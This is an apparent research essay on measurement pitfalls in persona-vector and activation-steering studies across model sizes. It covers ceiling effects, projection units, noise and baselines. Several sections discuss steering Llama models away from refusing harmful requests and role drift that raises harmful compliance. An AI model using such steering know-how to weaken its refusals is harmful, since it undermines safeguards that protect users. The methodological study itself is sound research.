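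Normalised gain is also very sensitive to errors near the ceiling. Suppose steering closes 40% of the remaining distance in two models, taking one from 95 to 97 and the other from 20 to 52. If both measured baselines are 2 points too low, the calculated gains are 57% and 41%. If they are 2 points too high, the gains are 0% and 38%. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) cites evidence that such errors can create an apparent link between starting score and normalised gain when none exists. Falls can also produce values below −1, although no rise can exceed 1. If humour in gpt-oss-20b had started at 80, for example, a drop of 27.4 points would give −1.37. Dividing falls by the baseline instead keeps the measure between −1 and 1.

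*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a prompt may barely change a model: its baseline may already be extreme, or the model may be hard to steer despite having room to change. The paper defines "steering capacity" as the distance from the baseline to the most extreme possible result. But its index divides the change by the full range of the scale, not by this capacity, so it doesn't correct for the baseline. If the extremes are exactly 0 and 1, the index equals the difference between the average scores, and a model that starts at 0.9 can never score above 0.1. The finding that larger models were more steerable may therefore partly reflect baseline differences.

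Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of answers that show the trait to answers that don't. They have no upper limit, so they avoid the ceiling unless a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, where they become infinite. Kelkar and colleagues use a related measure, the difference between the log-probabilities of the sycophantic and honest answers. Like Nadaf's log-probability margin, it requires fixed answers, and its scale may differ between models.

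Another option is to divide the gain by the spread of the scores, as Cohen's $d$ does. This has the opposite weakness near a limit, where the spread shrinks and makes small differences look large. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the more agreeable characters raised sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B by 1.28 standard deviations, which counts as a large effect. But the standard deviation was only about 5 percentage points, because the model was rarely sycophantic with any character.

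Researchers could also report the scores under both extraction prompts alongside the baseline, then compare the effect of steering with that of the trait prompt. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) similarly compares steering with preference training. Steering raised the rate at which a model followed a supplied text from 46.7% to 58.4%, while training raised it to 75.9%, so steering achieved 40% of the gain from training. The study reports all three rates because that percentage depends on both the baseline rate and the rate after training.

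The prompted endpoints may differ between models of different sizes. *Profile-LLM* (2025) describes Gemma 3 1B as unable to take on personality traits through prompting, whereas the 27B version adjusted its scores in response to words such as "a bit" and "very". Suppose a small model starts at 40, reaches 50 when told to show a trait and reaches 48 under steering. Steering then achieves 80% of the prompt's effect. If a large model goes from 40 to 95 with the prompt and to 75 with steering, steering achieves only 64% of the prompt's effect, although it raises the score by 35 points instead of 8. Placing a model's ordinary activations between its own two prompted states has the same weakness.

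Comparing only the traits or questions on which both models start at about the same level avoids dividing by anything. However, *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching on starting values can itself create bias through regression to the mean. If one model usually scores 30 and another 70, and researchers keep only the questions on which both scored about 50, some of those scores will by chance be unusually high for the first model and unusually low for the second. When the models answer again, the first model's scores will tend to fall and the second's to rise, even without steering. Researchers can remove this effect by using one set of unsteered answers to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure the baseline. The remaining questions may still be unrepresentative or very few.

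With only two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, no adjustment can separate the effect of the baseline from the effects of everything else that differs between them. *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome* discusses the same problem in health studies that treat one community and use another as the control. A fairer test of size would use several models from one family with similar post-training, ask them all the same questions, and steer each in both directions. If one model gains less than another when steered upwards but also falls less when steered downwards, a ceiling is unlikely to explain the smaller gain.

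## Reading one trait in two models of different width: why projections do not share a unit

The corrections for different baselines all start from a judge's scores. A researcher who distrusts the judge could instead measure the baseline by projecting the model's activations from its ordinary responses onto the persona vector. However, a projection is a length in one model's activation space, and two models can write identical text with activations of very different lengths. A projection of 20 in one model and 10 in another therefore does not mean that the first has twice as much of the trait.

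### Larger activations, same output

Each layer of a transformer has two sublayers: attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network. Most current models normalise the residual stream before each sublayer reads it. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all do this with RMSNorm, as Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out:

$$\text{Norm}(h)=\frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}\odot g,\qquad \text{RMS}(h)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}h_i^2}$$

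Here $d$ is the hidden dimension, $g$ is a list of learned weights, one per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying $h$ by any positive $c$ also multiplies $\text{RMS}(h)$ by $c$, so $\text{Norm}(ch)=\text{Norm}(h)$.

Sublayer $k$ reads the normalised vector and adds its output $F_k$ to the stream:

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+F_k(\text{Norm}(h_k))$$

Now multiply the embeddings (the vectors that tokens start as) by $c$, and multiply every sublayer's output by $c$ as well. The stream starts at $c$ times its old value. If it is still $c$ times its old value when it reaches sublayer $k$, then afterwards it is

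$$ch_k+cF_k(\text{Norm}(ch_k))=c\left[h_k+F_k(\text{Norm}(h_k))\right]=ch_{k+1}$$

so the factor carries through to the last layer. The model then normalises once more before it computes the probabilities of the next token, and this removes $c$. Every probability is the same as before, and so is the text.

Multiplying a model's activations by $c$ makes its persona vector $c$ times as long without changing its direction, because the vector is a difference between average activations. Every projection onto that direction also grows by a factor of $c$. With $c=10$, a sycophancy projection of 3 becomes 30 in a model that writes the same answers.

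The derivation needs small adjustments for real models. Implementations add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so the output changes very slightly unless that constant is multiplied by $c^2$. Some models use the same table for the embeddings and the output probabilities, so the factor has to be applied after the lookup. Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output, but the factor can go into that normalisation's weights $g$.

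*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the size of the residual stream as "close to free" when a model computes its output, but consequential in the backward pass, which works out how to update the weights. The scale of a finished model therefore probably reflects its training settings rather than chance. Two equally sycophantic models could have quite different projections because their developers chose different settings.

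The argument also requires the whole network to scale together. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, changed the norm at a single layer. They found that under strong steering, a modestly larger norm at the same angle reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. This is compatible with the derivation because the later sublayers kept adding outputs of their usual size, so enlarging the stream at one layer gave its existing content more weight relative to what they added.

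### How much norms differ in practice

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) recorded the residual stream at five layers of GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. At each layer, the mean norm was 4.8 to 20.1 times as large in GPT-J and Pythia as in Llama. The mean norm also grew over the five layers, by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Because the growth differs, no single factor would convert between any two of these models at every layer.

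A model's size is a poor guide to how large its activations are. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), changing the tense of a model's sentences took steering coefficients of 5 to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B but 100 to 250 in Qwen2.5-7B, with directions scaled to length one in both. Qwen generally had the higher activation norm, although its hidden dimension is smaller (3,584 against 4,096). *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found single activation coordinates of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama 3 8B were 30 to 40, in the final layers.

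The choice of layer alone can create a difference between models. Klerings and colleagues found that the projection onto the tense direction grew with depth at about the same rate as the activation norm, so the feature's share of the activation stayed roughly constant while its projection became much larger at late layers. A trait could therefore look stronger in a 64-layer model than in a 32-layer one just because the researcher read it after more sublayers had added to the residual stream.

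Within one layer of one model, norms are much more uniform. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the norm at the last token in four models and found a standard deviation of only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. In such models, dividing by the average norm or by each activation's own norm should give nearly the same result. The choice of norm may matter more for Gemma 2 9B, where Aparin and Gaintseva found a much wider spread at most layers than in Llama and Qwen models.

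The average also depends on which tokens it includes. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared models on a geometric measure and found that the first token in Gemma 3 12B had a norm about 11 times the usual one at layer 7. Without correction, the model's result was 17% to one side of a reference value. After any of several corrections, such as scaling all token vectors to the same length, it was 27% to 42% to the other side. Researchers usually average over response tokens to extract persona vectors, which excludes the first token of the conversation. But if they then divide by a norm averaged over whole prompts, that average includes the first token. In a ten-token prompt, one token with 11 times the norm of the others would double the average.

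### Four readings of the same two models

Suppose researchers extract a vector for the same trait from two hypothetical models. Model A has a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a residual norm of 50. Its trait-showing responses have a mean projection of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Model B has a hidden dimension of 5,120 and a residual norm of 200. Its trait-showing responses have a mean projection of 20, with a standard deviation of 8. In both models, the projections of trait-free responses average zero and have the same standard deviation as those of trait-showing responses.

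| Reading | Model A | Model B | Model B with all activations divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cosine (projection divided by norm) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Separation (projection gap divided by spread) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Projection divided by the spread over random directions | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

B's raw projection is twice A's. Dividing B's activations by 4, which would leave its output unchanged, makes its projection half of A's. To check any comparison for this problem, a researcher can multiply one model's recorded activations by some factor and rerun the analysis. If the conclusion changes, it depended on the unit.

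The other three readings pass this check but still disagree because they measure different properties. The cosine measures the trait's share of the whole activation, and that share is larger in A. Separation measures how easily a monitor could tell the two groups of responses apart. If each group's projections are normally distributed and the threshold is halfway between the group means, the monitor would misclassify about 0.6% of responses in A and 10.6% in B.

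The last row compares the trait direction with directions chosen at random. Projections of a vector onto random directions average zero and have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\text{residual norm}}{\sqrt{\text{hidden dimension}}}$$

which is about 1.6 in A and 2.8 in B. A random direction captures a smaller share of the activation in a wider model, since there are more directions to choose from. B's cosine of 0.1 is therefore slightly more unusual than A's cosine of 0.2. Whether that makes the trait "stronger" in B is partly a matter of definition.

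Dividing by the norm would be a mistake if the norm carried information about the trait. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this in seven models from 1B to 70B by training simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction of the activation did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the norm did little better than guessing. Character traits may well behave the same way, but these experiments did not include any.

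### What the hidden dimension does to a noisy vector

The example assumed that the researchers know the persona vector exactly. In practice they estimate it from a limited number of responses, and the error can grow with the hidden dimension.

Let $v$ be the true difference between the two averages and $\hat v$ the estimate from $n_+$ trait-showing and $n_-$ trait-free responses. If the responses are independent, the estimate equals $v$ plus an error that averages zero. The error is as likely to lengthen the vector along $v$ as to shorten it, but its components in all the other directions can only add length. The expected squared length is

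$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat v\rVert^2=\lVert v\rVert^2+\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{n_+}+\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{n_-}$$

where $\text{tr}(\Sigma_+)$ and $\text{tr}(\Sigma_-)$ are the variances of the two groups, summed over all coordinates. Suppose the variance is 1 in every coordinate, the true length is 10 and there are 200 responses on each side.

| | Width 1,024 | Width 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
| True squared length | 100 | 100 |
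| Squared length added by noise | 10.2 | 51.2 |
| Typical estimated length | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| Cosine between estimated and true vector | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Gap between fresh responses projected onto the estimate | 9.5 | 8.1 |

The trait is equally strong in both models, but the wider model's vector is 17% longer. When the researchers project fresh responses onto the estimated vectors, the wider model scores about 15% lower, because its vector points less accurately at the trait. The same estimation noise can therefore make a larger model look stronger or weaker, depending on whether a study reports vector length or projection. Sample size matters as much as width, because a coherence filter that left the narrow model with only 40 responses per side would make its vector as noisy as the wide model's.

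Assuming equal variance in every coordinate exaggerates the role of width. The formula contains the total variance, not the number of coordinates, and a wide model whose activations vary mainly along a few directions could have less total variance than a narrow one. Researchers can measure the total variance from the responses they already have and subtract the two noise terms from the squared length.

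Another option is to split the questions into halves, estimate a vector from each half, and take the dot product of the two vectors. The errors in the two vectors are independent, so they average out, and the expected dot product is close to the true squared length. Splitting by question rather than by response matters because answers to the same question resemble each other. If the dot product is near zero or negative, the data contain little sign of a consistent trait direction. The cosine between the two vectors also directly measures how noisy each model's vector is.

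### Random directions are too easy to beat

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Many studies treat a cosine well above this standard deviation as evidence of a real relation. In a model of width 5,120, the standard deviation is 0.014, so a cosine of 0.08 would seem far too large to be chance.

A result from Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5-14B gives reason to doubt that. Nadaf measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations in three published versions of the model, trained respectively on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Nadaf then calculated an index, from 0 to 1, of how similar the three shifts were.

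| Comparison | Similarity index |
|---|---|
| The three fine-tuned models | 0.90 |
| Reference from resampling, average | 0.110 |
| Reference from resampling, upper 5% | 0.140 |
| $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.014 |

The resampled reference is about eight times the theoretical floor of $1/\sqrt d$. This made no difference to the conclusion, because 0.90 is far above both. But a value of 0.08 would have been nearly six times the floor and still below the average of the resampled reference.

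Part of the gap arises because Nadaf removed a component common to all three shifts before comparing them, which can leave the remainders correlated even if they share nothing else. The removal can't explain the whole gap, since the reference was even higher before it, at 0.159. It is also not entirely clear how Nadaf built the reference. The main text describes matched random adapters (small sets of added weights, like those that fine-tuning produces), while an appendix describes resampled shifts.

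Uneven variance is a likely cause. The formula $1/\sqrt d$ assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, but real ones do not. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, models with very large activations in their middle layers needed only one or two directions to account for 50% to 90% of the variance there. Other models needed hundreds. If most of the variation lies in a few directions, two unrelated differences will often point along the same ones. When the variances along the main directions are $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\ldots$, a better approximation replaces $d$ with

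$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

which equals $d$ if all the variances are the same and 1 if a single direction has all of it. A floor of 0.110 corresponds to only about 83 effective dimensions.

This would change the last row of the invented example. If both models had 50 effective dimensions, the spread over typical directions would be about 7 in A and 28 in B. The trait projection would be 1.4 times the spread in A and 0.7 times the spread in B, so A would now rank above B, and neither ratio would be large.

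Researchers can easily build a suitable reference for persona vectors. Within each question, they can shuffle the trait-showing and trait-free labels among the responses, recompute the vector, and repeat this about a thousand times. The shuffled vectors have the same width, sample size and uneven variance as the real one, so their lengths and separations are what to expect if the labels meant nothing. For the projection of ordinary responses, vectors for unrelated traits are a stricter reference because they also come from opposing instructions.

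This kind of reference is good for deciding whether a model has a direction for the trait at all, but less useful for ranking models. With a few hundred responses, the real vector will often exceed every shuffled one in both models, by a number of standard deviations that depends on the sample size.

### Subtracting what never changes

The cosine has a weakness that the simple rescaling check does not reveal. Some coordinates of the residual stream are huge but almost constant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that these massive activations can dominate the norm while contributing little to the variation between inputs. They enlarge the cosine's denominator without adding information about the trait.

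Suppose that model B's activation, with a norm of 200, includes a constant component of norm 180 at right angles to the persona vector. Removing the constant leaves a varying part of length $\sqrt{200^2-180^2}$, or about 87, which raises B's cosine from 0.1 to 0.23. If A has no such component, its cosine stays at 0.2, which is now lower than B's. Separation stays at 2.5 because a constant shifts both groups equally.

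Real models seem to differ enough for this to matter. Jeong's average cosine for neutral sentences is 0.997 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B and 0.491 in Mistral 7B Instruct. When vectors of length one have an average cosine of $\rho$, the part that varies between them has a typical length of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is about 0.055 in Gemma and 0.71 in Mistral. A trait that took up the same share of the variation in both models would have a cosine 13 times as large in Mistral.

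Centring, which means subtracting an average activation before calculating the cosine, removes the constant, but the position of zero then depends on which average is used. A model can be above zero when the average is the mean over neutral text, and below it when the average is the mean over ordinary chat responses or the midpoint between the two prompted groups. Every model therefore needs the same rule and the same texts. For a raw projection, the choice of average shifts all of a model's readings by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

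Separation is not affected by the unit or the constant, so it is the safer default for testing whether a trait is readable. It still depends on the spread of the responses. A response average over 400 tokens is usually less noisy than one over 100, so if the larger model writes longer answers, its separation may be higher for that reason alone. Truncating all responses to the same number of tokens would remove most of this difference.

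### Placing a model between its own extremes

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, avoid a common unit by using each model's own prompted states as the ends of a scale. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), takes the average activations under a trait-promoting, a trait-avoiding and a neutral prompt, written here as $\bar h_+$, $\bar h_-$ and $\bar h_0$. The position of the neutral state is

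$$w=\frac{(\bar h_0-\bar h_-)\cdot(\bar h_+-\bar h_-)}{\lVert\bar h_+-\bar h_-\rVert^2}$$

This is 0 at the trait-avoiding end and 1 at the trait-promoting end, and the method sets anything outside that range to the nearer end. Multiplying every activation by $c$ multiplies the top and bottom by $c^2$, so $w$ stays the same. PVNI then converts the position into a trait score, using the judge's average scores $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the responses at the two ends:

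$$\text{score}=s_-+w(s_+-s_-)$$

The conversion matters when one model follows the prompts less fully than the other. Suppose a small model scores 40 and 60 under the two prompts, a large one scores 5 and 95, and both score 55 under the neutral prompt. If activations move in proportion to the trait, $w$ is 0.75 in the small model and 0.56 in the large one. The higher $w$ suggests that the small model has more of the trait, but both values convert to a score of 55. However, the conversion reintroduces the judge's errors.

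Ma and colleagues tested PVNI on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using ten sets of questions and then ten rewordings of the trait instructions. PVNI's scores varied less than those from personality questionnaires or from judging the models' open-ended answers. The difference was clearest for extraversion in Qwen, where the standard deviation across question sets was 15.3 for judged answers and 2.5 for PVNI.

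A stable score can still be wrong, though, and for extraversion the methods disagree about which model has more of it.

| Measure of extraversion | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged open-ended answers | 58.8 | 39.3 |
| PVNI | 42.9 | 51.0 |
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 | 74.0 |

Qwen scores about 20 points ahead on judged answers but 8 points behind on PVNI. The reversal also appeared with the reworded instructions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both questionnaires agree with PVNI, but they rely on the model's description of itself, which may have little to do with how it writes. Llama's neuroticism level shows a similar gap between the two methods, at 12.1 from judged answers and 32.1 from PVNI.

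One possible cause is that the neutral state does not lie between the two ends, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Both trait prompts ask the model to act a part, while its ordinary answers come from its usual assistant character. The neutral state could therefore lie far from the line between the two prompted averages, and the projection would not measure that distance. Researchers could report the distance for each model as a fraction of the distance between the two averages. If that fraction is much higher in the larger model, comparing $w$ makes little sense.

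Estimation noise also biases $w$, pulling it towards 0.5 when the noise is equal at both ends. The estimate of $\bar h_-$ appears in both differences, so its error adds a positive amount to the numerator, and the errors of both ends add to the denominator. With the earlier figures, a true position of 0.9 would be measured as about 0.86 in the model of width 1,024 and 0.76 in the model of width 5,120, and a true position of 0.1 as about 0.14 and 0.24. The wider model would therefore seem to have a milder personality on every trait. Using separate trait-free responses for the two differences removes the error from the numerator, and the subtraction used for the vector's length corrects the denominator.

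Nobody has yet shown how PVNI behaves across sizes, since all three test models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### How the Assistant Axis study compares its models

*The Assistant Axis* covers three models of different sizes and families, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and mostly avoids comparing their raw projections. It extracts vectors for 275 roles, such as jester and consultant, from each model's responses to the same 240 questions, then computes the principal components, which are the directions along which the role vectors vary most.

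To compare the main component across models, the study calculated its cosine with every role vector, which gave each model a list of one number per role. The correlation between any two models' lists was above 0.92. Fantastical characters were at one end and roles close to the usual assistant at the other. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

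These correlations don't require a shared unit or hidden dimension, but they don't measure magnitude. If the roles were twice as spread out along the component in one model as in another, the correlation would be the same. The correlations therefore support the claim that the models order the roles similarly, but not that the distinction is equally strong in each.

The study placed the default assistant on a scale from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest role projections. On the main component, the assistant was only 0.03 from one end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other nine components. This scale is similar to PVNI but takes its ends from hundreds of roles instead of two prompts. Because two extreme roles define the whole scale, adding one very strange character could move the assistant's position. The sets of roles also differed somewhat across models, because a role needed at least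 ten responses that expressed it well enough, and the number of usable vectors ranged from 377 to 463. A percentile among roles that every model could play would be more robust.

The study reports one unitless quantity that reflects magnitude. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Rescaling and constant components do not affect this share, but the mix of conversations does, so a fair comparison needs the same prompts for every model.

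The interventions also used each model's own scale. The study set steering strength relative to the average residual norm on chat data, and it used the 25th percentile of each model's own projections to limit how far activations could drift from the assistant. Each plot of raw projections in the main text shows a single model. To support its claim that therapy-like and philosophical conversations move models away from the assistant, the study compares conversations within each model and then notes that all three show the pattern. This is a sound way to use raw projections.

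Another experiment in the study suggests how to give projections a common meaning. The researchers had a model play a role in its first answer, recorded the projection, and then made a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. With such data for several model sizes, researchers could find the projection at which each model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and compare other readings with that point. The correlations are only moderate, so this would work better for averages over many conversations than for single answers. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses.

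## Steering Llama models from 7B to 70B: an apparent decline with size

The lack of a common unit also affects steering, because a vector of a given length has a stronger effect in a model with smaller activations. Two 2025 studies used the same range of coefficients in small and large Llama models. One concluded that steering weakens with size. The other found a similar maximum effect in both sizes, but the larger model remained steerable at higher coefficients. The models date from 2023 (Llama 2) and 2024 (Llama 3), so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones.

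### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models towards and away from refusing harmful requests. They used contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Like a persona vector, the steering vector is a difference between average activations, but the activations come from multiple-choice questions instead of the model's own writing. In one question, a user asks for help stealing money. Option A is a refusal and option B contains tips. The model reads the question once with each answer attached, and the researchers record the activation at the last token. Extraction uses no judge or filter, so neither can explain a difference between sizes.

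At each layer, Ali and colleagues averaged the differences and rescaled the result to the average length of the difference vectors. They added or subtracted this vector at every token position, one layer at a time, and measured the change in how often the model refused. Because they tried every layer of every model, the comparison does not depend on one fixed layer suiting all three. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers.

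To summarise the results, they fitted a curve to the largest effect $y$ in each model, where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions:

$$y=0.081+2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The curve shows effects of about 20.8 percentage points at 7B, 9.1 at 13B and 8.1 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B. If the test set had 50 questions, as in Panickssery and colleagues' study, the gap between 13B and 70B would be half a question.

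The curve has three fitted parameters and only three data points. A curve of this form can pass through almost any three steadily falling values, so a close fit does not show that the decline is exponential or would continue at a fourth size. The curve also gives impossible values for small models, such as a change of 166 percentage points at 1B. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite trend in the Pythia models: the average steering effect roughly tripled between 160M and 6.9B and levelled off above 2.8B. That study steered towards simple concepts instead of refusal, so both results can be right.

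### Three explanations for the decline

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. The results fit this explanation poorly. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so steering at 40% depth leaves about 19, 24 and 48 layers after the vector is added. Going from 19 to 24 remaining layers coincides with a drop of nearly 12 points, while going from 24 to 48 coincides with a drop of only 1.

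A second possibility is that the larger models were steered more weakly. Ali and colleagues did not set the coefficient relative to the residual norm, and *How Far Can You Steer?* points out that rescaling the vectors to an average length does not correct for this. Repeating the experiment at equal relative strength would help separate the two explanations, since drowning out should still make the larger models respond less.

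The third explanation is that the models already refuse most of the time. Ali and colleagues use this argument to explain why steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. They argue that safety training had pushed the models towards refusal, which left more room to lower the refusal rate than to raise it. They do not apply this argument to the differences between sizes, although a larger model that refused more often would also have less room for its refusal rate to rise.

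A baseline close to the ceiling can reduce the effect of steering in both directions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B on yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism. Within a moderate range of strengths, each unit of steering changed the log-odds of the trait-matching answer by about the same amount, so the probability followed an S-curve. On such a curve, a shift of 1.2 in log-odds raises a 74% refusal rate by 16 points or lowers it by 28, but it raises a 95% rate by only 3 points or lowers it by 10. A high baseline in the 70B model could therefore produce a small effect even if the vector worked just as well.

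Panickssery and colleagues' results for the two smaller models allow a partial check. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer when they steered at layer 13 with coefficients of −1, 0 and +1. The last two columns give the changes in log-odds.

| Model | −1 | 0 | +1 | Shift away from refusal | Shift towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | −1.37 | +1.04 |
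| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | −1.02 | +0.55 |

The ceiling explains little of the difference between the 7B and 13B models, where Ali and colleagues' curve falls most. The two baselines are only 4 points apart, and the 13B model moved less in both directions even in log-odds. Part of the difference may come from the layer, because steering usually worked best at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. The push may also have been unequal.

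Panickssery and colleagues also show how strong the ceiling effect can be at a fixed model size. After they fine-tuned the 7B model to refuse, it scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.99 at the same three coefficients. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that this model could not be steered, although the scores had room to fall across nearly the whole scale.

These results don't measure how often the models would refuse in conversation. When the original 7B model answered in free text, its refusal scores were 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale, so steering had almost no effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* reports a similar problem in four models of 7B and 8B, where steering towards refusal left the average free-text score slightly below its baseline. The decline in Llama 2 may be specific to tests in which the model chooses between two letters.

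### The stretched dose curve in Llama 3

Ali and colleagues suggested trying stronger vectors in larger models. Ali also worked on a study that did this, *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* by Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025). It tests Llama 3 Instruct 8B and 70B on behaviours such as honesty, power-seeking and the Big Five personality traits. The researchers first searched the layers at strengths of +1 and −1, and chose layer 15 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 70B model. They then varied the strength from −10 to 10 and averaged the results over behaviours.

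Steering increased the share of answers that matched the target behaviour at strengths up to 2 in the 8B model and up to 6 in the 70B model. The maximum increase was about the same. Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as a horizontally scaled version of the smaller one's. If $f_8$ and $f_{70}$ are the increases at strength $\alpha$, then roughly

$$f_{70}(\alpha)=f_8(\alpha/3)$$

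To see how this affects a comparison at a fixed strength, suppose that the small model's increase peaks at 20 percentage points at strength 1 and returns to zero at strength 2, and that the large model has the same curve stretched by a factor of three along the strength axis.

| Strength | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15 | +6 |
| 1 | +20 | +11 |
| 1.5 | +15 | +15 |
| 2 | 0 | +18 |
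| 3 | below zero | +20 |

At strength 1, the large model seems about half as steerable. At strength 2 it seems far more steerable, and a comparison of the peaks shows no difference. A study that used only strength 1 would therefore report a decline with size, as Ali and colleagues did. This doesn't prove that the Llama 2 curves were stretched in the same way, and a smooth stretch with size would not explain why nearly all of the decline came between 7B and 13B. Testing for a stretch would require steering all three models at a range of strengths.

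The 70B curve may be stretched only because of the units used for steering strength. If the 70B model's vector was a third as long relative to its residual norm, plotting the results against relative strength would make the two curves line up. If the 70B curve were still wider then, the larger model would actually be more tolerant of strong steering. Hao and colleagues leave the ratio of vector length to residual norm for future work.

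The similar peaks are also weaker evidence of equal steerability than they seem. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline limits the increase, so two models with similar baselines could have similar peaks because both reached the ceiling. The peak also varied widely between behaviours, with a standard deviation of about 10 points in each model, so the models could have differed on individual traits despite their similar averages.

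The layer search may have put the 70B model at a disadvantage. If strength 1 is a weaker intervention in that model, the search found the layer that responds best to weak steering, which may not be the layer with the highest peak effect across strengths. Searching layers and strengths together would avoid this.

The two models' peaks were similar only on questions like those used to build the vectors. Hao and colleagues also wrote a more realistic set of 540 questions, and on these steering had no clear effect on the target behaviour in either model.

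### Do larger models tolerate stronger steering?

On those 540 questions, the 70B model's coherence fell much more slowly as steering strength increased. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering, perhaps because they learn more robust representations. But the strengths were the same raw coefficients as before. If each unit steered the 70B model less strongly, its coherence would fall more slowly even if it was no more robust. In addition, the judge was Llama 3 70B Instruct, so the larger model was scoring its own answers.

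Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, suggest the opposite. The table shows the change in score relative to the unsteered model at strength 2, for vectors built from different numbers of examples.

| Model | 1 example | 3 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7% | −4.8% | +3.3% | +2.1% | +3.2% | +3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0% | −17.3% | −12.4% | −13.8% | −7.4% | −8.4% |

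The 70B model did at least 10 percentage points worse at all ten sample sizes in the study. This is surprising because, on the behavioural questions, strength 2 was well within the 70B model's useful range but at the end of the 8B model's.

The losses with very few examples may have little to do with the target behaviour. A vector from a single pair of answers contains the difference between the letters A and B, which could bias the model towards one letter on any multiple-choice test. With more examples, the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, so this difference mostly cancels. Comparing the vectors from 55 or 89 examples is therefore safer, and the gap there is still 11 or 12 points. Hao and colleagues used only 285 MMLU questions, so an unluckily low baseline might explain why the 8B model appeared to improve, but it is less likely to explain the whole gap.

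The coherence and MMLU results could both be correct, because a model can write fluent sentences while getting more facts wrong. But together they do not support a general claim that steering degrades larger models less.

Two other studies avoid raw coefficients and also reach different conclusions. Aparin and Gaintseva set steering strength by the angle between the steered activation and the concept direction, which does not depend on the residual norm. Strong steering increased perplexity more in Llama 3.1 70B than in the smaller models, so by this measure the large model was more fragile. However, they steered every model at 75% of its depth, much later than the layers Hao and colleagues used.

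In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) matched models on the effect of steering instead of its strength. They steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question, choosing strengths at which the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B then stopped partway through its answer, started again and gave a better one in 3.8% of cases. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models, including one with 27B parameters. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

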